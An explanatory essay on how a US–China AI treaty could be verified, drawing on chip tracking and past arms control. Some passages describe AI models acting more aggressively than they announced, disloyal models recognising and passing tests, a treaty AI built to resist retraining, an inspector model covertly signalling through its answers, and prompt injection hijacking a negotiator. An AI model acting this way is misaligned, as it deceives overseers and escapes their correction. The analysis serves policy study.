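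AI 2027's superintelligent engineers might achieve this, but the calculation is closer to Veld's scenario, in which the signatories need nearly a year to make enough new chips.

Governments could go faster by switching off old chips. If the stock of chips doubles every year, the new chips after six months would amount to 41 per cent of the original stock. If governments had also switched off about 79 per cent of the old chips by then, the new ones would make up two-thirds of those still running. The world would have about 62 per cent of its original computing power, a large loss but much milder than Veld's shutdown of nine-tenths. Fitting sealed boxes around existing chips might avoid some of this loss, if the boxes prove secure enough.

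AI 2027 also suggests replacing the most important chips first, so that breaking the deal would hurt the country that did it fairly early on. In its example, a country that defects already faces resistance from the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that runs on the new chips. If infrastructure doubled every year, reaching 30 per cent would take about six months. Until then, the treaty would depend mainly on ordinary inspection.

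### What exists in late 2026

The methods that governments could use soonest are the least technical. Whole-lab inspection, as Choussat and Khoja propose it, needs almost no new equipment. The hardware is much less advanced:

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visits and checks of serial numbers | In use for export controls |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Long-established elsewhere, with uncertain results for AI |
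| Location by signal delay | A commercial product that customers install |
| Re-running work and recording network traffic | Pilots on small numbers of chips |
| Sealed boxes with a secure processor | Designs and research |
| Meters inside chips, proof of training and hardware off-switches | Research |

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as software that customers install to estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the tool so that American officials can audit their chips, and that it would also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as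 Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply.

Re-running is at an earlier stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, with devices that record the network traffic. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Both descriptions come from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, so they are the builders' own account. Hostile testing is probably the most useful work at this stage, because treaty equipment has to withstand an opponent with a state's resources.

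*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms that treaties most need are still in research and development. It names meters that count a chip's operations, methods of proving what a training run did, and hardware off-switches. Baker and colleagues reached a similar judgement a year earlier. They outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but thought a cheat could probably get round the hardware layers until much more research was done.

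Estimates of how long it will take to introduce checks depend on who might try to evade them. Avellar and Grunewald believe that governments could introduce location checks in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four. Avellar and Grunewald are concerned with smugglers, and consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive. Checks under a treaty between rivals have to work against a government that owns the data centre, employs everyone in it and may have years to look for a weakness.

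### The Chip Security Act

Smuggling has also led Congress to consider chip tracking. Republican and Democratic members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Avellar and Grunewald report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips that leave the United States. It does not prescribe a technique, so inspections, sworn statements by companies and signals from the chips would all qualify, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

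The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling it new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

In mid-November the Senate was considering adding the bill to the annual defence legislation. Foster expected more support because American authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, had smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the export laws.

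Under the bill, American officials would know where a chip is but could not turn it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to confirm that it has a licence before connecting.

### Why Beijing distrusts American tracking

TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether its location features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. China has reasons to worry even if Nvidia is telling the truth. Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays, and American officials want the results to keep chips out of China. A map of a country's AI chips would also help anyone planning to sabotage them, as the United States might threaten to do in the standoff that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

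Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that international agreements could use later. The engineering experience would probably carry over, but the control arrangements would have to change. In an agreement between equals, China would need to examine the firmware, help run the landmarks and receive the same information about American chips. Foster's licensing proposal would make this harder to negotiate, because a chip that needs American permission to run has the kind of off-switch that China's regulator fears.

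## AI systems as negotiators and as treaty enforcers

Checks on chips may eventually show which AI system a data centre is running. The treaties in AI 2027 and in Veld's scenario also depend on the signatories knowing what the jointly built system will do, and on each government knowing that the AI that negotiated for it was on its side.

An appendix to AI 2027 says it is impossible today to design an AI system that would pursue a compromise between US and Chinese interests or enforce a treaty between the two countries. It predicts that this will become easy once researchers can reliably make a superintelligence follow a written specification, since a treaty is also a written text. Replacing the old systems with the new one would still be tricky, but neither country would have to rely on the other's goodwill.

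### Dividing a prize by calculation

In AI 2027, the two AI systems divide space by something close to a game-theoretic calculation. The best-known calculation of this kind is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains, with each gain measured against what that party would get if the talks failed.

Suppose two parties are dividing 1, and would get 0.5 and 0.1 without a deal. If the stronger party's share is x, they maximise

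(x − 0.5)(1 − x − 0.1)

which is highest when x is 0.7, leaving 0.3 for the weaker party. Failure would waste 0.4, and the deal gives each of them half of that on top of what it could have had anyway.

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. First, the parties never pass up a division that both would prefer. Second, parties in identical positions get equal shares. Third, the units in which a party measures its benefits don't affect the result. Fourth, removing an option the parties would not have chosen doesn't change their choice. Two AI systems that accepted these conditions could apply the rule instead of haggling, but they would still have to agree on what each would get without a deal, and Fearon's rivals have reason to bluff about that.

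| Stronger party without a deal | Weaker party without a deal | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3, by a successful bluff | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 0.3, because the weaker party has built new weapons | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 0.7, by a bluff | 0.4, by a bluff | None, although both would gain from one |

In this example the weaker party gains as much from a bluff as from an arms build-up. Rivals who expect their AI systems to settle by such a calculation therefore have a reason to arm first, much as Agent-4 does in Veld's scenario. Caution also reduces a party's share. If neither party has anything to fall back on, and one party's satisfaction grows in proportion to its share while the other's grows only with the square root of its share, the second, more cautious party gets a third. Elara-3's dread of war weakens its side in much the same way.

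### One successor with two sets of goals

A system that carries out a compromise needs a rule for trading one party's goals against the other's. The usual rule is to maximise a weighted sum,

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each party, and w is the weight on the first party's goals. No other outcome would then be better for both.

A merged system works best when the parties want different things. DeepCent-2 hardly cares about Earth, so the system could leave Earth to the Americans and DeepCent-2 would lose almost nothing it values. Merging works badly when both parties want more of the same thing. Suppose the first party's weight, w, is 0.7. If each party values space in proportion to its share, the weighted sum is highest when the first party gets all of it. If the benefit to each party grows with the logarithm of its share, the first party gets 70 per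 cent. So two governments could agree on a weight of 0.7 and get very different results depending on how the designers measured the goals.

Governments would also struggle to supply U₁ and U₂, because officials disagree about what their country wants and the next government may want something else. A treaty avoids much of this difficulty because it lists each country's obligations without having to specify its other goals.

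In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that each state keep its own AI agents, which would follow the government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a named treaty. Before acting, an agent would use some of its computing time to work out whether the treaty allows the action. The treaty might forbid agents to break into another country's critical networks, support a coup, or carry out AI research at an uncontrollable pace.

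Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that states would then need less intrusive monitoring, because a rival that trusted the agents to refuse would have less reason to watch. They also think such agents could hold a leading country to its promises to share the benefits of AI, which would help with Fearon's commitment problem. The agents could interpret the treaty under the normal rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the signatories could write special rules and appoint a tribunal. Each state would be legally responsible for what its agents did.

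They acknowledge that the scheme faces technical, legal and political hurdles. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the central technical assumption, that an AI system can reflect on whether an action is legal and refuse if it isn't. Even if AI systems can do this, a government could give the forbidden job to an ordinary agent or a human. The scheme therefore needs checks on chips to show which agents a state is running. Consensus-1 closes that gap with chips that run nothing else, but each country has to give up its own systems.

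### Agents that read each other's code

Computer programs have one advantage over Fearon's gunslingers because a program can show its opponent exactly how it will decide. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores higher by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and get 1.

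In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of it, and otherwise refuses. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program refuses and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It lets both players make binding promises without an outside enforcer, but cooperation fails if the two programs differ by even a comma.

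In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. Some programs cooperated, some pursued the highest payoff and some were deceptive. So language models can already play this kind of game, but they submit ordinary code that another player can follow line by line.

The models themselves are much harder to inspect. The code that runs a language model is short and mostly describes how to multiply numbers together. The model's behavior depends on its weights, which may number a trillion, and nobody can work out from them how it will behave in an untested situation. A rival with a full copy could only run it and watch, and even that could mislead, because the same weights behave differently under different instructions.

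Two governments could, however, compare fingerprints of the files to confirm that they are running the same weights and instructions. The exchange of chips for Consensus-1 achieves this. The check comes close to Tennenholtz's test for an exact copy, but the players in his game also know what the copied program does.

### How AI negotiators have behaved

AI systems negotiated with people before the current models appeared. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances, and scored more than twice the human average in an online league. Cicero was built only for that game, while most newer experiments use general-purpose language models.

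In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent then bargained with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations, all on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old OpenAI model.

Agents instructed to be friendly reached agreement more often. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the parties could trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, reaching more deals earned them more points overall. But when they reached a deal, friendly agents got less out of it, while dominant agents got more. The contest also showed that one party can slip text into a message that the other party's model treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. In treaty talks, one government might use it to take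 over the other's negotiator through the negotiation itself.

The contest used imaginary stakes and the same model on both sides, so it can't show how two rival superintelligences would bargain. It does suggest that an agent whose instructions favour agreement gets more deals but on worse terms, and Elara-3 has the same problem.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then privately and simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

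The models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's moves matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis had turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but won six of the eight with one. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. A simulated accident turned that campaign into all-out war.

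No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. For treaty talks, this is less worrying than the models' failure to do what they had announced, because every game ended with a winner and conceding meant losing ground. A government might test an AI negotiator on fishing quotas before trusting it with nuclear weapons, but in Payne's games good conduct at low stakes was a poor guide to conduct at high stakes. With only 21 games and three models, the pattern may not hold more widely.

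Models also differ in the advice they give, and the same model can advise different clients differently. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put tens of thousands of questions about deterrence and crises to eight models, according to KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025). GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini chose it in up to 45 per cent. The models tended to give more aggressive advice to an imaginary American, British or French diplomat than to a Russian or Chinese one.

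The language of a prompt may also affect what an AI system recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same crisis and changes only the language of the question. The rest of its title suggests that asking in Japanese can make a model less likely to recommend a strike. A treaty between the United States and China would normally have equally valid English and Chinese texts. If an AI enforcer is this sensitive to language, the signatories would have to check that it interprets both texts the same way.

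AI systems have done better as mediators. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups of people find common ground. Group members each wrote an opinion on a political question, and the system drafted a group statement, then revised it in response to their criticism. Members preferred its statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But the participants had little reason to hide their views, whereas a government could lose out by telling a mediator its true position, as the bargaining example shows.

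### Persuading the people who sign

Both fictional treaties also need human approval, so it matters how well an AI system can argue for one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, covers 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a human or an AI system argued for it. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

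The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Replies with more checkable claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

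Officials could therefore take the easy precaution of making every AI system in the talks write briefly and slowly. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. That is somewhat reassuring if a treaty needs months of public debate, but much less so if a leader has to decide within days.

The participants were volunteers in online surveys, and a President with advisers who disagree may be harder to persuade. However, AI 2027's appendix on persuasion says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

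### What governments use AI for

Governments already use AI systems to support negotiations, mostly by handling documents. IBM's Cognitive Trade Advisor has answered negotiators' questions about trade treaties that might otherwise have taken days or weeks to answer, according to Foreign Policy's *How AI Could Revolutionize Diplomacy* (2023). The US State Department uses AI to translate and summarise, and the United Nations used the Remesh platform to collect the views of thousands of Libyans during the late-2020 peace process, according to Mint's *Singapore's top diplomat has been talking about the uses of AI*. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself an assistant that searches his speeches and transcripts.

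CSIS's Strategic Headwinds program looks for possible terms to end the war in Ukraine. Its developers used 374 peace agreements, along with news reports and expert assessments. Users enter their priorities, and the program drafts a deal and estimates how acceptable each provision would be to the main parties, according to UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, a summary of an article in *The Economist*. The article quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, as enthusiastic about AI's potential in security talks.

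The clearest statement from a serving negotiator about using AI comes from Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of President Putin. On 27 November 2026 he said that an AI system can suggest what a diplomatic agreement might look like and then how the text could better reflect Russia's position, according to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes that he did not say whether he had used AI in his talks with the Americans about Ukraine.

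Other officials are warier. New Zealand's foreign ministry does not allow AI to be used with classified information, according to its reply to an information request (MFAT, 2025). That rules out much of what matters in a security negotiation. ABP Live's *Did Iran Use ChatGPT For 10-Point Proposal?* reported that US Vice President Vance dismissed an Iranian peace proposal as "probably written by ChatGPT". He gave no proof, and CNN reported that the text had come from Iranian officials. For now, suspicion that AI wrote a proposal can make it easier to reject.

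No government has said publicly that it let an AI system settle the terms of a treaty. Going from Dmitriev's drafting assistant to Safer-4 is therefore a very large step, and nobody has publicly tried anything in between.

### Testing a negotiator's loyalty

AI 2027's appendix on training explains that a company can train a model on written rules but can't check whether the training worked. A government therefore can't be sure that its own AI negotiator has adopted the rules, however many tests it runs. A model that behaves well may have adopted them, or it may be following them for now because that serves some other goal. It may also follow them only in familiar situations, and a negotiation over the future of the planet would be unfamiliar to any model.

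More tests help only if they give a disloyal model new chances to fail. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that their negotiator is disloyal. A loyal model always passes a test, and a disloyal one passes nine times out of ten. One pass lowers their estimate to 18 per cent, and ten independent passes lower it to 8 per cent. Now suppose instead that nine out of ten disloyal models recognise every test and pass it, while the rest fail the first one. The estimate then stays at 18 per cent even after ten passes.

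One reader cited Anthropic research against Plan A. By that reader's account, a model had concealed some of its behaviour while it could recognise tests, and auditors could readily inspect only a small part of its internal activity. Officials who read an AI negotiator's stated reasoning might therefore miss most of what determines its behaviour.

Even when a model's stated reasoning is available, it can also be a poor guide to what the model will do. The models in Payne's games wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its opponent's false alarms might be hiding a real nuclear strike, predicted that no strike would come, and lost to one. GPT-5.2 described its nuclear campaign as "controlled". An official who read this reasoning a turn earlier would have had some warning, but not a reliable forecast.

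### Could two governments verify a treaty-enforcing AI?

A jointly built AI is in one respect easier to inspect than a national one. A country that hands its own model to a rival lets the rival study it for weaknesses, as China would have done by handing over DeepCent-2 in AI 2027. Consensus-1 belongs to both countries, so both can have its weights, training data and every record of how it was made. This makes Coe and Vaynman's security requirement much easier to meet, although the country with the better training methods would have to reveal some of them.

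With that access, engineers from both countries could choose the data together, supervise the training, re-run samples of it and confirm that every data centre received the same weights. This would make it much harder for either government to cheat the other. But it would not show that the system had the agreed goals, because training on an agreed text doesn't guarantee them. That is a scientific problem, which more goodwill or access would not solve.

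The joint system, Consensus-1, has to resist retraining, since a government could otherwise cancel its promise by changing the system. But this also means nobody can correct the system if its goals turn out to be wrong. The signatories could allow changes that both governments approve. That would help if an error hurt both of them, but a government that benefited from an error could refuse to fix it.

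A much less capable enforcer would be easier to trust. Two governments could build a system that only compares data centre records with the treaty's limits and reports anything suspicious to human inspectors. They could test it on thousands of staged violations and replace it if it missed too many. The system would make inspection cheaper, but it could not force anyone to comply, so the treaty would still depend on what governments did after a warning.

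### Drafters, advisers and inspectors that forget

A modest argument for using AI in treaty-making is that it saves labour. Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, expects AI to draft communiqués in minutes and check decades of treaties for consistency. He thinks a delegation of five with good AI tools might match the drafting and analysis of fifty people, which would help small countries. As an example of the workload, a former UNESCO official in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which involved 55,000 public comments and the positions of 193 countries.

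Mohan also worries that officials will be tempted to let AI systems decide, even though the systems can make serious errors about history or present circumstances. Balakrishnan is enthusiastic about the systems, yet he says that a diplomat can delegate work but not accountability. Asha Hemrajani, a security researcher in Singapore, told Mint that opponents could hack or manipulate the systems and cause a strategic miscalculation.

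Even drafting an agreement gives the drafter some power over it. In 2025 the United States proposed a 28-point peace plan for Ukraine. According to Gândul, Reuters reported that Russians had written the underlying document and passed it to American officials, and European and Ukrainian leaders objected strongly because the plan favoured Moscow. An AI system that wrote the first draft for both sides could favour one of them in the same way, and hundreds of pages of fluent text would make the bias harder to find.

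A bolder use is to let an AI system inspect secrets that no foreign human may see. Two governments would agree on a model and on a question, such as whether a laboratory has exceeded the training limit. The model would read the laboratory's files on a computer with no outside connection and answer yes or no. Engineers from both countries would then erase the model, and with it any knowledge of weak points in the inspected country's defences, which a human inspector would remember. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, rivals can always make a deal if inspection reveals nothing of military use, so an AI inspector could remove one of the main obstacles to agreement.

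The host would still decide which files to put on the computer, and could plant text in them to influence the answer, as with the prompt injections in Vaccaro's contest. The inspecting country, in turn, might have secretly trained the model to send a message through its answers. With 49 yes-or-no answers, the model could identify any square metre on Earth. Five answers can distinguish only 32 possibilities, so the host would want to keep the list of questions very short.

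## What nuclear, chemical and naval arms control required

Rival states have already tried most parts of the scenarios' settlements with other weapons. They have capped their largest warships, monitored each other by satellite, stationed inspectors at each other's factory gates and worked on measuring instruments that both sides could trust. Most of this experience comes from nuclear arms control. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major agreements of this kind for all other weapons since the Second World War.

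### Ships and silos

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 tested a cap on weapons that were large and easy to count. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the first three. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. There were no inspections. Governments told one another when they began building a ship and how big it would be, and they learned more from naval attachés, newspapers and published budgets.

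The conference took less than three months. Japan was asking for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but US codebreakers were reading the telegrams in which the Japanese government told its delegates they could settle for 60. An AI system that had broken into the other side's communications would give its government the same advantage.

The cap on battleships held fairly well, so the navies competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927, and the three largest navies agreed on limits only in 1930. A cap on training runs would probably push AI companies similarly towards whatever it didn't limit, such as letting existing models work longer on each problem. The treaty ended because Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. It then built the 64,000-ton *Yamato* behind screens, and American intelligence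 underestimated the ship's guns for most of the war.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first strategic arms agreements, SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in May 1972, after two and a half years of talks. SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors each for shooting down missiles. To check compliance, both countries relied on national technical means, mainly satellites, and promised not to interfere with each other's. Neither agreement allowed either country to send inspectors into the other's territory.

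Satellites could count missile launchers because a silo takes a long time to dig and is hard to mistake for anything else, but they couldn't count the warheads inside. The United States and the Soviet Union both put several warheads on each missile, and their combined strategic warheads roughly doubled over the next decade. AI inspection would have a similar gap, since a satellite may find a data centre with 10,000 chips but can't detect a better algorithm.

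Detecting a violation did not end it quickly either. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The radar gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage in those six years, but a covert AI project might produce one in much less time.

### Who goes first

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority own or manage every uranium mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the controls worked. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first, destroying all existing bombs within three months, and setting up controls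 afterward.

Each plan required one country to act first and trust the other to follow. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have had the Americans disarm before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

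AI 2027 avoids this problem by having both countries replace their chips at the same pace. That was impossible in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs to give up. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China terms once an American victory is certain. This is much closer to the sequence Baruch proposed, and Beijing would have the same reason to refuse it as Moscow did.

### Germ weapons and secret reactors

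The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

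The case is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people at its height. If it averaged half that number over 15 years, it had

15,000 × 15 = 225,000

person-years of work before one decisive defection. That is a yearly risk of about 0.0004 per cent per employee, more than 200 times lower than the 0.1 per cent assumed earlier for a frightened AI research team. Most employees did not know the programme's full purpose, so the risk among those who did was higher. But a closed state kept a very large project mostly secret for 15 years, and a covert AI project could be far smaller.

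Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) describes Britain as one of the main proponents of a protocol that would have included visits to suspected sites. Talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it thought inspections would expose company secrets without catching cheats.

Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the nuclear sites that Iraq declared. They regularly visited the reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings at the same complex and elsewhere. Inspectors discovered how far the work had gone only after the Gulf War.

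After inspections limited to declared sites failed in Iraq, governments gave the IAEA more access to undeclared places and more information from intelligence agencies. Baker finds that the earlier system repeatedly missed secret facilities, though every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. The newer system has a good record, with no known major failures, but he knows of at most a few serious attempts to cheat it. An AI treaty that at first covered only registered data centres would roughly repeat the arrangement that failed in Iraq.

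### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 is the best precedent for letting a rival's inspectors in. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

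Inspections began soon after the INF Treaty took effect. In the first 60-day round, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American sites. Some missiles were in countries that had not signed the treaty, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that those countries had to consent to inspections. Canada and Mongolia, which host the rivals' data centres in AI 2040, would also have to consent.

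Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one factory. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the Americans chose Votkinsk, near the Urals, because it had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, which looks very similar from outside. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. They checked every departing vehicle long enough to carry a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

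A length test is a very good inspection rule because it is cheap, hard to dispute, and lets trucks too short to carry a missile pass without revealing their contents. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the limit on cables between groups of chips. Inspectors could also wait at the gates of chip factories, but an AI chip fits in a suitcase, so they would have to search people as well as trucks.

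The INF Treaty's inspection procedures had to be revised repeatedly. A joint commission met 26 times in 13 years and made 16 amendments to them, according to the U.S. Department of State. This record partly supports Plan A, which expects officials to settle such questions as they arise, but the INF negotiators had agreed in writing who would meet and what they could change. In AI 2027 and in Veld's scenario, no government can amend the treaty, so it would have to be right the first time.

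Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, although its missile ban continued. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Keeping the monitors at the Votkinsk factory gate would not necessarily have helped, because they could check only what left that one factory.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that large-scale inspection of private industry is possible. Its inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants, and chemical companies helped to shape the rules. By 2023, member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Members may also demand a short-notice inspection of any suspected site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so, because accusing a major power is risky and the inspection may find nothing. MIRI's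 draft treaty gives its council a similar power, which could go unused for the same reason.

### Instruments that both sides could trust

The INF Treaty required the destruction of missiles but let both countries keep the nuclear warheads. Inspectors usually can't confirm that an object is a warhead without learning something about its design, which the owner wants to keep secret. Scientists have spent decades trying to build an instrument that can identify a warhead without revealing its design. This work is the closest precedent for the jointly designed chips in AI 2027.

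An information barrier is a processor between a detector and its display. Plutonium gives off gamma rays that reveal its mixture of isotopes. The barrier compares the gamma-ray measurement with an agreed threshold and shows only "pass" or "fail". An AI inspector that reads secret files and answers yes or no would do the same job.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who headed the IAEA's office for it, describes three tests:

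1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is there at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in weapons?
3. Is the mass above an agreed minimum?

Material that is 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 16 and passes. Material with 92 and 8 per cent has a ratio of 11.5 and also passes. The inspector can't tell the two apart, or tell whether the plutonium came from a warhead. The negotiators considered verifying actual warheads but decided this raised far greater security problems.

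Their working assumption was that losing about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. By comparison, *AI 2040*'s upper estimate is that China could hide 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

By November 2001, after dozens of meetings and workshops, the two countries were close to agreeing on a model text, and the group reported that it had found no technical obstacle. But a separate plutonium agreement had already drawn political attention away, and the new Bush and Putin governments lost interest. Shea (2001) noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that neither country had ever made a legal commitment to use the system. Scientists demonstrated a working prototype in 2009, but by then there was no agreement to use it under.

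Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007. Their battery-powered instrument used standard commercial parts, and in 2012 the team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version would be easier to check. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) calls the instrument a research tool and says that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. The team published the designs and code in 2016, when the project ended.

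Getting both sides to trust the instrument was harder than the physics. The host fears that it secretly records the full measurement, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged its light to show "pass", so each side wants to be the last to examine it. One partial remedy is to build n identical instruments, choose one at random for use and take the others apart. Someone who has rigged a single instrument then has a 1/n chance of escaping detection, or 10 per cent with ten instruments. But this catches only tampering that engineers can recognise, and the host won't let the inspectors take home an instrument that has measured a warhead.

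An exercise in 2010 showed many other ways an inspection can go wrong. Norwegian inspectors visited a British site that stood in for the weapons laboratory of "Torland", a fictional nuclear power. The hosts would not provide building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't tell whether the seals would work, whether someone could fool the detector or whether material might leave by another route. Safety rules on fire and explosives also cut into their time. The inspectors left unsure of what they had seen, even though both governments wanted the exercise to succeed.

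Neither instrument came into routine use. The Trilateral Initiative had a purpose but lost its political support. The British–Norwegian work had steady support, but there was no treaty to use it for, and Plant thinks it was partly a way for a divided Labour Party to show progress on disarmament while keeping Britain's weapons. The United States and Britain, which are allowed to share nuclear secrets, have had an easier time, but they still describe their first 15 years of joint work as a basis for developing equipment (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017).

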